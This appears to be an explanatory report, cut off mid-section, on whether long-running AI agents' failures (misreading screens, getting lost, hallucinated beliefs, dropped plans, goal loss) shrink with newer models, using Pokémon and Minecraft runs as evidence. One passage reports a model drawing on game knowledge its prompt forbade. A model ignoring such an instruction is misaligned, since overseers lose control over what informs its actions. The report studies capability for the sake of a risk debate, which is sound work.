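# Which failures of long-running AI agents shrink as models improve, and which persist

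## What are the five ways a long-running agent goes wrong, and what would it mean for one to shrink?

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and replies with text. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the buttons of a video game. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A long-running agent repeats that loop for hours or weeks, until its history no longer fits into what the model can consider at once. Such agents fail in five recognisable ways: they misread the screen, get lost, act on things they made up, drop their plans and lose sight of the goal.

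Whether these failures shrink as models improve matters to a dispute about risk. Some people who doubt that current AI will become dangerous base part of their case on failures they think better models would not remove. An agent that cannot keep to a plan for a week is unlikely to carry out a harmful one over a month. That part of their case will eventually fail if the failures shrink with each generation of models, but if they come from the way engineers build agents, it will hold until someone builds them differently.

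### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model reasons over this input and returns either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. Each cycle of input, reasoning and action is a step, and a single request can take hundreds of steps. An agent playing a game uses the same loop, with a screenshot in place of the file and a button press in place of the command.

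The software that does all this is called the harness. It includes the tools, the prompts, any maps it supplies and the handling of memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the history each time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the interface to Claude as stateless, so the harness must include past actions, tool descriptions and instructions in every turn. An agent can recall what it did an hour ago only if some text about it is still in the prompt.

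A prompt can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the amount of text and images the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Quality can drop well before the window is full. Anthropic calls this "context rot": a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens rises. It attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind current language models, in which every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has 100 million pairs, and one ten times as long has 10 billion. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and steeper for some models than for others.

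When the context window fills up, the harness compacts the older history into a summary so that the agent can keep working. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, then continues from that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction can drop a detail that looks useless at the time but turns out to be crucial 500 steps later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* treats these choices about what to keep as irreversible, and describes keeping a complete log outside the window from which the agent can fetch earlier parts of the history. This is only a partial remedy, because something has to prompt the agent to look in the log.

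Agents also write notes to files that they read again later. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept maps and running tallies over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon. Notes survive a compaction, including any mistakes in them. In one of the recent memory experiments summarised in Lorica's (2026) *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, an incorrect note about a location kept sending an agent the wrong way until an offline review caught the error. Correct notes can also go unused. One agent framework in Lorica's summary stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each task, and the right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

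The agent depends on notes because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen while it works. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and says that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. An agent that finds its way through a maze on Monday won't know the route on Tuesday unless it is still in its context or its notes.

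Agents with frozen weights can still improve on the job. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory used verdicts and corrections on its own work to solve 22 of 84 tasks that had previously been out of reach. With Mistral Large, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a baseline whose stored documents never changed. It is less clear whether such gains carry over to weeks of open-ended work, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Weights also need not stay frozen. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that two Google researchers, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, published a method in October 2026 that gives a model a scheduled offline phase for moving what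 it picked up in use into its long-term weights.

### Five types of failure

In an invented example, an agent playing a game has to find a ledger in the archive of a large building and carry it to the front desk.

- *Visual misperception* is failing to see, or wrongly identifying, something that is on the screen. The archive door is in plain view and the agent describes a blank wall.
- *Navigation failure* is seeing the surroundings correctly but failing to find or follow a route through them. The agent names the door across the courtyard and walks into the same dead end twelve times.
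- A *hallucinated belief* is a false claim about the situation that the agent produced itself and then acts on. The agent writes in its notes that the door needs a red key, which nothing in the game has suggested, and goes off to look for one.
- *Plan abandonment* is dropping a workable plan, or stopping early, while still holding the goal. The agent sets out to search five floors for the ledger, searches two and gives up.
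- *Goal loss* is behaviour that the original goal or instructions no longer govern. After a compaction the agent begins sorting the archive's shelves and never comes back to the ledger.

These failures have distinct definitions, but they are often hard to tell apart in a recording. If an agent walks past the archive door, it may not have seen the door. It may have mistaken it for a cupboard, perhaps because of a bad note rather than poor vision. Or it may have recognised the door but stopped looking because it had already decided that the ledger was elsewhere. The button presses would be the same in all three cases. The agent's written reasoning helps a little, but an agent that never mentions the door could have either missed it or ignored it.

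An experimenter could tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. They could first add a line of text giving the door's position. If the agent now goes in, the trouble was probably perception. If it still walks past, they could delete the notes and run it again.

Large studies of failure mostly label finished logs instead, which takes less work but is less precise. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked where the runs went wrong, and two language models acting as judges then sorted the mistakes into 10 broad families and 88 fine categories. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.66 on the family but only 0.30 on the fine category. Both judges were Gemini models, so two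 unrelated models might well agree less. Human annotators' agreement was higher, at 0.73, on the simpler question of which step was the first mistake.

A second difficulty is that one failure causes another. An agent that misreads a sign may record a false note, then rely on that note to end a search that was going well. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a single failed run to have several labels. Rahman and colleagues separate root faults, which start a problem, from cascades, which follow from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, made up 45.1% of all the mistakes they classified, but only 35% of those actions were root faults, so counting the most visible failures would mostly have meant counting the effects of earlier ones.

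### What "shrink" can mean

A failure type can shrink in three ways. Its rate per run or per step can fall, its share of all failures can fall, or its onset can move later, so that the agent works longer before the failure occurs. It can easily shrink in one of these ways but not the others.

Suppose an old model fails 80 of 100 runs, 20 of them because of planning failures, and a new model fails 30 of 100, 15 of them because of planning failures. Planning could now be called the dominant failure, because its share of failed runs has doubled from 25% to 50%. But planning failures have fallen by a quarter, from 20 to 15 per 100 runs.

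Published figures are often shares of failures, which don't measure how often an agent fails. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of planning with large collections of tools, "irrecoverable drift" (the agent starts well, then leaves every valid path to the solution) accounts for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures. That share could be the same whether GPT-5.4 failed 90% of its tasks or 5%. Shares can also add up to more than 100%, because one run can fail in several ways. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examines 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro by hand and finds limits of exploration in 38, memory trouble in 27, stagnation in 13 and an inability to plan in 2, or 80 labels in all. Planning looks like the main problem in the first study and a negligible one in the second. Part of the reason is surely that the tasks differ, but the studies also define planning failure differently. *PlanBench-XL* includes runs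 that go wrong partway through, while *OdysseyArena* counts only failures to form a high-level plan at all.

The confusion matters for claims about persistence. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger base models alone are unlikely to resolve the dominant failures of long tasks, partly because planning and memory problems account for so many of the failed runs. The mix of failures in one generation of models is weak evidence for that, since in the invented example planning failures came to dominate while becoming rarer. Their other evidence is more relevant. They find that the success rates of different models converge towards low values as tasks get longer, but the two models they plot, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, belong to roughly the same generation. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) goes further and attributes long-horizon planning failures to structural limits of step-by-step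 reasoning rather than model capacity. If so, the rate of these failures should hardly fall from one generation to the next under similar conditions.

Onset adds a complication, because people give better models longer tasks. Say an old model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping its plan at each step. Over a run of 1,000 steps the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A new model halves the risk to 1 in 2,000, and the average onset moves from step 1,000 to step 2,000. On the old task its chance of failure is now 39%. Its users, encouraged, set it tasks of 4,000 steps, where the chance is 1 − 0.9995^4000, or about 86%. The model has improved by every like-for-like measure and its users see more abandoned plans than before. (The formula assumes that steps are independent, which they are not: Rahman and colleagues found that one wrong step makes the next far likelier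 to be wrong.)

### Early obstacles hide later ones

The rate per run can also mislead, because a run that stalls when the agent cannot read the screen never reaches the puzzle that would have tested its planning. We can fill in the invented example by assuming that every other failure is a vision failure that comes before the puzzle, and adding a second new model with even better vision.

| Out of 100 runs | Old model | New model A | New model B |
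|---|---|---|---|
| Stall on vision | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| Reach the puzzle | 40 | 85 | 95 |
| Fail the puzzle through planning | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Planning failures as a share of all failures | 25% | 50% | 86% |
| Planning failures per 100 runs that reach the puzzle | 50 | 18 | 32 |

Model B has more planning failures per run than the old model, and they make up a far larger share of its failures. It is still the better planner, because it fails about a third of its attempts at the puzzle, while the old model failed half. The last row is the fairest of these measures of planning, but it isn't perfect, since the 40 runs in which the old model got past its poor vision may have been unusually lucky. If the old model had stalled on vision every time, it would have recorded no planning failures. The two planning failures in *OdysseyArena* may partly reflect this effect, because an agent that settles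 early on a poor strategy may never reach the point where a good plan would matter.

Harnesses also affect which obstacles an agent meets, and engineers change harnesses from one model generation to the next. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for its more advanced models. Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Anthropic raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% only by letting it filter the output of its own tools. In an experiment that Lorica describes, more explicit instructions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. An older model whose harness gives it a text map of every room can therefore fail at a puzzle that a newer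 model, working only from screenshots, never reaches.

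## How far did each new model get in the same game?

The longest public record of successive models attempting one task comes from Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game released in North America in 1998. The player explores towns, caves and buildings, catches and trains creatures, and wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders. The player then crosses Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles, and battles the Elite Four and the champion. A player who loses a battle continues from the last healing point, so losing never ends the game. How far an agent gets therefore depends mostly on whether it finds a way past each obstacle before someone stops the run.

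### Claude Plays Pokémon

Anthropic's first attempts at the game, in June 2024, went badly, according to Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?*. Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong* reports that David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming the game on Twitch in February 2025 to coincide with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In Hershey's open-source starter code, the harness sends Claude each screenshot along with some facts about the state of play, which it reads from the emulator's memory. The blogger qingze examined this code in July 2026 in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The streamed version added a knowledge base that Claude wrote for itself, a navigation tool, and a second copy of Claude, the critic, which helped keep the knowledge base in order. It also had an overlay to help the model interpret the pixel art, according to Engadget's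 *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

Most of the figures below come from viewers who followed the stream, and they are approximate.

| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Second town | 14,000 | Still in the town at that count |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3 badges | About 35,000; a public run of over 200,000 got no further | Team Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym |
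| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 3 badges | No single count, but faster than 3.7 Sonnet to the same point | The same two places |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 badges, Victory Road | 230,000, and still there | Boulder puzzles |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 8 badges, Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there | Boulder puzzles, for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | Finished the game | No comparable count | Nowhere for good |

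The record barely moved for nine months. Four Claude models came out after 3.7 Sonnet and got no further in the story. *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) relayed a Wired report that Claude 4, launched in May 2025, had played for a whole day by itself. But Opus 4 won the same three badges as its predecessor. Hours of unbroken play are a poor measure of ability, because an agent walking in circles can keep going indefinitely.

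Counting badges is also a flawed measure, because an improvement too small to get a model past the next obstacle doesn't show up, and one just large enough to do so looks bigger than it is. Opus 4.7 finished the game partly because it could make out the floor switches in Victory Road, which Opus 4.6 had often mistaken for items or decoration. People who had followed both runs thought Opus 4.7 was smarter, but not by much.

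Comparing models at the same number of steps avoids the problem of gates. Anthropic did this in its post on harness design, which qingze quotes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in the second town with 31 note files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files sorted into directories, and a list of lessons from its own failures.

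The biggest gain between consecutive models came with Opus 4.6, which reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 took 199,000 steps before it came near Victory Road: 29,000 on everything before the Silph Co. office building, 50,000 inside it, 8,000 in the Safari Zone and 112,000 in a mansion on Cinnabar Island. But it spent four fifths of those steps in two buildings, looking for a single key in each. A luckier search could have saved tens of thousands of steps, so a more than sixfold gap in steps may come from a much smaller gap in ability.

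### What changed besides the model

Hershey changed the harness several times between models, sometimes adding help and sometimes removing it. By the time of Opus 4.5, the harness labelled the spinning floor tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout as obstacles and waited for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. The hideout was one of the two places where every earlier model had stalled. The changes made it easier, though not trivial, so Opus 4.5's first real breakthrough was partly due to the harness.

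For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool that zooms in on part of the screen and another that stores screenshots for later. He also let the model send longer sequences of button presses in a single step. By then he had removed the critic, much of the general advice in the prompt, and a set of hints about reading the screen. He had also dropped the limits he originally set on note files and button presses to prevent mistakes.

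The new tools probably did not decide the outcome. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without zooming in, and viewers thought the stored screenshots helped only slightly. Longer button sequences are harder to rule out as a factor, because a step counts once no matter how many buttons the model presses in it. A model that walks down a corridor in one step where its predecessor needed five has a lower total even if it plays no better. One viewer guessed that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, so the table gives no step count for Opus 4.7.

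Giving models identical tools would not make their step counts fully comparable, because models use the same tools differently. In qingze's own harness, which allows up to five presses per call, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3, while Opus 4.8 had never used more than three in earlier informal runs. Step counts therefore partly reflect how many presses a model commits to at once.

The obvious remedy would be to run the old models in the new harness, but nobody seems to have done this for a whole game because of the cost. *Research Notes*, which describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, estimates that getting Claude through Mt. Moon, an early cave, could take 50,000 steps and about $1,500. The experimenter preferred to give the model more help.

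So each entry in the table rests on one run, or at best a few. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran five models several times each on the same harness, up to the defeat of the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, another game in the series. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 hours 25 minutes on its fastest run and 20 hours 45 minutes on its slowest. When one model's times can vary threefold over the opening stretch of a game, a single run is weak evidence of a modest difference between two models. Luck also helped Opus 4.7, which threw away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig out of caves. Earlier Claude models had used that escape in desperation, undoing hours of their own work on the puzzles.

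None of this explains the whole trend. The gap between a model that cannot leave the second town in 14,000 steps and one that wins three badges in the same number is too large to be luck. Hershey also removed a good deal of help between 2025 and 2026, and Claude still got further. The record supports the claim that newer Claude models are much better at the game, but not an exact measure of how much better each one was than the last.

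### Gemini and GPT finished earlier, with more help

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, ran the model on a stream modelled on Claude's. Published accounts give times of 813 hours and 406 hours, which come from two separate runs, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

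The 813-hour run was a development run that began on 28 March, and Zhang changed the harness whenever the model got into difficulty. The second run took 406.5 hours and used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a finished harness that Zhang left alone. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's information page, Zhang launched the second run on 17 May, then restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside Claude 4. This is why sources disagree on its starting date.

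| Model | Game | Hours | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 813 | About 106,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 406.5 | About 36,800 |
| o3 | Red | – | 18,184 |
| GPT-5 | Red | – | 6,470 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 108 | 9,454 |

Gemini's second run took half the hours and about a third of the steps, although it included an optional dungeon the first had skipped. Each step took roughly 40 seconds, up from 27. The improvement cannot be credited to the newer model alone, because Zhang had spent the first run removing the obstacles the earlier model met.

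Zhang's harness did much more for Gemini than Hershey's did for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to read the Game Boy's pixels, so the harness translated the game's memory into text. For part of a run Zhang removed the images altogether, and the model played about as well without them. The harness also had two helper agents, which were copies of Gemini with their own prompts. One planned routes through mazes, often up to 50 button presses long and in extreme cases 150. The other solved boulder puzzles, including those in Victory Road, the cave where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 later stalled. Gemini got through the cave with this help, so its success there doesn't show that a model from May 2025 had better judgement than one from February 2026.

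*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the two projects while Zhang was still adjusting his harness, and warned that the comparison was not a rigorous benchmark. Zhang later addressed some of that criticism by removing help from the harness. Around March 2026 Gemini finished Blue with no minimap, no ready-made helper agents and no table of walkable squares, although it could write its own Python scripts to find routes. That harness was roughly comparable to Claude's, so with similar help Gemini was about two months ahead of Claude rather than a year.

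OpenAI's models look faster still. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps, against 18,184 for o3. These are almost certainly cycles of the model, each of which can cover many paces, although TechRadar described them as steps taken by the character. GPT-5.1 then finished Pokémon Crystal, the longer sequel, in 108 hours, perhaps three times as long as a person needs. Its harness was fairly lean, but it included a minimap that filled in as the model explored, and a good text map makes up for much of a model's weak vision. The prompt also pushed the model to explore everything first.

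Karten and colleagues conclude that the public runs are not comparable, because the games, harnesses and criteria all differ. We can't say, for example, whether a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro is better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. Their own test uses the same harness for every model. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while the average human took 1 hour 22 minutes. GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini and Claude families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest spread. The test compares laboratories fairly, but only on the opening of one game, and it was not meant to compare a model with its predecessors.

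Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race in which the two models played the same game on stream at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the champion and a hidden final opponent, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges by then. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the newer model was at least twice as fast and cites an estimate of eight times as fast. This was only one race, but the game and the developer were the same for both models, so it is better evidence of progress between generations than anything in the Claude record. It shows a large gain on a task where the harness already handled much of the visual perception.

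### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to a caption on Anthropic's time-lapse video, the model had only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helpful tools, according to the announcement.

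Taken at face value, this would be the strongest result in the record, because the model did better with less help. Three months earlier, Karten and colleagues had reported that no frontier model made real progress in their long-play track without a sophisticated harness. But Anthropic did not release the harness or publish the step count, cost or number of attempts. "Vision-only" can also mean different things. Of nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze studied, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots, and that one had no memory and stopped after 100 steps. Some described as showing only the screen also added coordinates from the emulator's memory to the prompt.

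So qingze built a harness and tried it. At each step Fable 5 received one screenshot, enlarged but otherwise unaltered, and the text of its own notes. It had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes. Every 20 steps, the harness compacted the history and discarded the images. The game, a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, kept running while the model thought. The prompt contained no advice on Pokémon and told the model not to rely on anything it remembered about the series.

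On 13 July 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps (qingze calls them turns), at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the 2,000-step cap, it was on the next route with three Pokémon and had cost $73.50 in total. Most models from the previous year had needed far more help to get that far. According to qingze, the best frontier models got less than 1% of the way through Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench, an academic benchmark that also gives models only screenshots and buttons.

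The replication supports Anthropic's claim for roughly the first tenth of the game, but qingze's extrapolation to the rest is shaky. qingze estimates that a full playthrough would take tens of thousands of steps and cost in the low thousands of dollars, because a person needs about 25 hours and the run's 2,000 steps advanced the in-game clock by 19 minutes. That ratio gives about 158,000 steps and $5,800. qingze's later estimate that the run covered 10% of the story gives 20,000 steps and $735. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but the pace varied widely in the table of Claude runs, where Opus 4.5 used more than half of its first 199,000 steps in one mansion. It is quite possible that Fable 5 finished the game as Anthropic described, but reaching the first badge isn't enough to establish that.

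### How much of the game had the model already read?

While preparing the logs for publication, qingze read the model's reasoning and found descriptions of events that had not happened yet. At step 78, Fable 5 had just chosen its first Pokémon. It wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it would then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to the professor. The game first mentioned the parcel at step 219.

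The parcel is the best evidence here that the model used prior knowledge of the game, because the name of an item that has not yet appeared cannot come from the screen. The rival's choice is weaker evidence, since a model could guess it from the way such games usually work. The reasoning that qingze read is also a summary, so it may not match what happened inside the model. The log has other signs of prior knowledge. On Route 3, the model recognised a minor trainer as the boy with a famous line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. It also read place names in Chinese and wrote about them in English, with 304 mentions of Viridian.

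The prompt had forbidden all this, in capitals. qingze argues that an instruction of a few hundred tokens cannot switch off knowledge stored throughout the weights, and that a model with no prior knowledge could not recognise a dialogue box either. Fable 5 arguably did obey the prompt, since it treated what it remembered as a prediction and waited for the screen to confirm it. Still, the run tests something narrower than exploring an unknown world by sight, because the model largely knew the route and used its vision to follow it.

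Two further runs suggest how the model does when that knowledge is thinner. In Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese, Fable 5 did not get past the first route in 763 steps over three starts. qingze attributes this to vaguer memories of Crystal, but the evidence is weak because the session was short and Crystal is an older game with a smaller, coarser picture.

The second run is more informative because Fable 5 had probably never read a guide to the game, which came out in Chinese in January 2026. *The Brave Wanderer*, by qingze, describes the run, made about a month after the FireRed one with the same model and harness. The game is fan-made, and the player joins the villains of the series. After 2,000 steps and $113.44, Fable 5 was halfway through the first mission. It had written 80% more text than in FireRed and used the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264.

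qingze estimates that the model completed about 10% of FireRed's story and about 1% of the fan-made game's. These percentages exaggerate the gap because the fan-made game is much longer. Measured in human playing time, the model covered 2.5 to 3 hours of FireRed and 40 to 60 minutes of the fan-made game, a ratio of about three to one. Part of that gap reflects difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, since qingze concedes that the fan-made game opens with a harder maze. The fan-made game was also not entirely new to the model, because it reuses buildings from FireRed and the model remembered that one of them had password doors. qingze has proposed a cleaner test that would keep FireRed's graphics and rules but rearrange its map, so that the model's memories would mislead it.

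Every model in the tables had text about these games in its training data, including the ones that failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already knew the names and order of the gym leaders, but it stalled because it could not see or find its way well enough to use what it knew. Prior knowledge could explain the progress only if it grew from model to model, and there is some sign that it did. In its first run, Gemini got out of a town where Claude had struggled, because it remembered that the exit was behind a tree on the east side. Later Claude models knew this too. qingze suggests asking several models the same detailed questions about FireRed to see whether newer or larger ones remember more, but has not yet published the answers.

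Memory seems to inflate how far every model gets, with a somewhat larger effect for the newest ones.

 That would make the gains between generations look somewhat larger than they are, without creating them.

### Since July 2026

Apart from qingze's two runs, nobody seems to have published a long Pokémon run with a model newer than Fable 5, and no one has independently repeated the full FireRed playthrough.

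The most substantial new game run is in Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game that players usually finish by defeating a dragon. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) described how four agents running Google's newest model defeated the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The route from the start of the game to the dragon has thirteen interdependent steps, so the team had to follow a long plan. The agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 messages and died 605 times, or about once every three minutes.

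The median human player takes 45 hours to finish the game's main story, while four agents running for 27 hours used about 109 agent-hours. The agents also played on the Easy setting. More importantly for a comparison with Pokémon, they acted through programs rather than a screen and keyboard, so the run did not test whether the model could interpret what was on a screen. Minecraft is also one of the most thoroughly documented games in the world, so the agents may have succeeded partly through memorised knowledge, as Fable 5 may have in FireRed.

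## Do newer models still misread the screen?

Newer models misread the screen much less often than the models of early 2025 did, and they need less help to read it correctly. But some of the older models' apparent vision errors had another cause. Claude Opus 4.5 walked past objects that it recognised easily elsewhere, and a sharper picture would probably not have helped it much.

### How a model takes in a picture

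According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. An image w pixels wide and h pixels high therefore uses ⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers, which is its only information about that part of the image. A single list may have to represent the corner of a door, some floor and half a character.

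The Game Boy's screen is 160 by 144 pixels, and Pokémon Red lays out its world in 16-pixel squares. At its original size, the screen takes up 36 patches, and a door or floor switch fills about a third of one. If the harness makes the screen seven times as wide and seven times as high, it takes up 1,440 patches, and the same switch covers sixteen. The enlarged picture contains no new information, but the model gets many more numbers describing the switch. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, which include an unenlarged Game Boy screen.

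A small image can still be readable, though. qingze found that the model could read Chinese dialogue in FireRed even at the original size of 240 by 160 pixels, or 54 patches for the whole screen, so several characters must have shared a patch. Models see far more text than cave floors in training, which may be why the dialogue gave less trouble than the scenery.

Large pictures also lose detail because the model shrinks them first. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude shrinks an image to the largest size that keeps its proportions and stays within limits on the longest edge and on tokens. Before Opus 4.7, those limits were 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. A screenshot from a 4K monitor, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, shrank to 1,456 by 819, so an icon 24 pixels wide reached the model about 9 pixels wide. OpenAI's models do something similar. In an example from OpenAI's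 *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches at full detail, which exceeds GPT-5.6's limit. A lower detail setting cuts it to 2,500 patches.

Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, or about 3.75 megapixels, which is more than three times the limit of earlier Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The icon on the 4K monitor now reaches the model 16 pixels wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model applies the higher resolution automatically and uses more tokens as a result. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels uses 2,691 tokens, up from 1,560. A context window of 200,000 tokens can therefore hold 74 screenshots, down from 128, so an agent that keeps its screenshots has to compact its history sooner.

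The new limits should make little difference to a Game Boy game. The old ones already allowed the screen to be enlarged sevenfold with every pixel intact, and the new ones only allow a larger enlargement of the same pixels. Anthropic had already stated the 1,568-pixel limit in April 2024, so the improvement in Claude's vision between then and Opus 4.6 probably came from better training rather than a higher limit.

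### From near-blindness to the Victory Road switch

In early 2025 no model could consistently tell doors, buildings, trees, characters and obstacles apart in Pokémon Red. The game opens with a choice between three creatures, each in a ball on a table. One regular viewer of the Claude stream showed that screen to several models of the time, and all of them had trouble saying where the balls were or which creature each one held. Some accepted the wrong creature by accident.

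Engadget interviewed Hershey that spring for *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, which gives poor vision as one of the main reasons Claude struggled and describes pixel art as hard for all AI systems. Claude also saw only screenshots, with nothing in between, so it could not watch its character bump into a tree. Hershey's harness supplied facts from the game's memory, partly so that a misread screen would confuse Claude less. Models without such help scored very badly on VideoGameBench in 2025, though Fable 5's FireRed run has since made those scores out of date.

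By November 2025, Opus 4.5 no longer had trouble finding doors, and it recognised gyms, shops and healing centres as soon as they appeared. Earlier models had sometimes described their own character as a stranger in a red hat, but Opus 4.5 did not. It could also pick out Erika, the fourth gym leader, from a line of similar figures.

One reader of these observations objected that the newer model might simply have seen more pictures of Pokémon in training, since nobody new to the series could identify Erika from a figure sixteen pixels square. That may well be true of Erika, but it is a weaker explanation for doors, which the model doesn't need to know by name.

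Opus 4.7 improved further in 2026. It could see the Victory Road switches and the small trees that block some paths, and with the zoom tool it could tell which way the floor arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout pointed.

### Seeing and attending

Opus 4.5 lost far more time by overlooking things it could see than by being unable to see them. Erika's gym stands behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. Opus 4.5 knew that cutting was somehow involved, but it spent about four days, or roughly 8,000 steps, walking around the top of the building and trying to pass through walls and cut through the roof. Then it gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. On one recorded pass, it had walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after it had stopped looking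 for one.

Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps at a single spot in the hideout. The floor there has arrow tiles that send the character sliding, and the only way forward was over two of them, just to the character's left. Opus 4.5 had correctly identified that its goal lay to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times but seemed to detect the arrows on fewer than five visits. Near the goal it also confused the arrow tiles with green boxes and kept trying to step onto the boxes, though elsewhere in the game it told the two apart most of the time.

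These two episodes come close to a controlled experiment. The model's weights didn't change between its visits to the gym, and the tree looked the same each time, but the text in the context window changed, including what the model was looking for. So the picture contained enough information for the model to find the tree, and something else kept it from using that information. The viewer who described these episodes suspects that the model's attention filters out whatever seems irrelevant to its current aim. People do this too. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The viewer's idea describes the model's behaviour well, but it remains a guess about the mechanism, because nobody appears to have tested it by examining the model's internal workings on these screens.

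The harness may partly explain the failure on the arrow tiles, because it labelled them as obstacles. In a list of changes that Levine quotes, the developers say they did this to stop Claude's navigation tool from walking onto the tiles by accident. But the tiles were the only way forward, so the label gave the model a reason to look elsewhere even if it read the screen correctly. The gym tree had no such label, so the harness can't account for both failures.

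The opposite error, seeing an object that the model is looking for but that isn't there, also became more common when Opus 4.5 was close to its goal. This error belongs with the beliefs that agents make up.

### Did Opus 4.6 see the switch?

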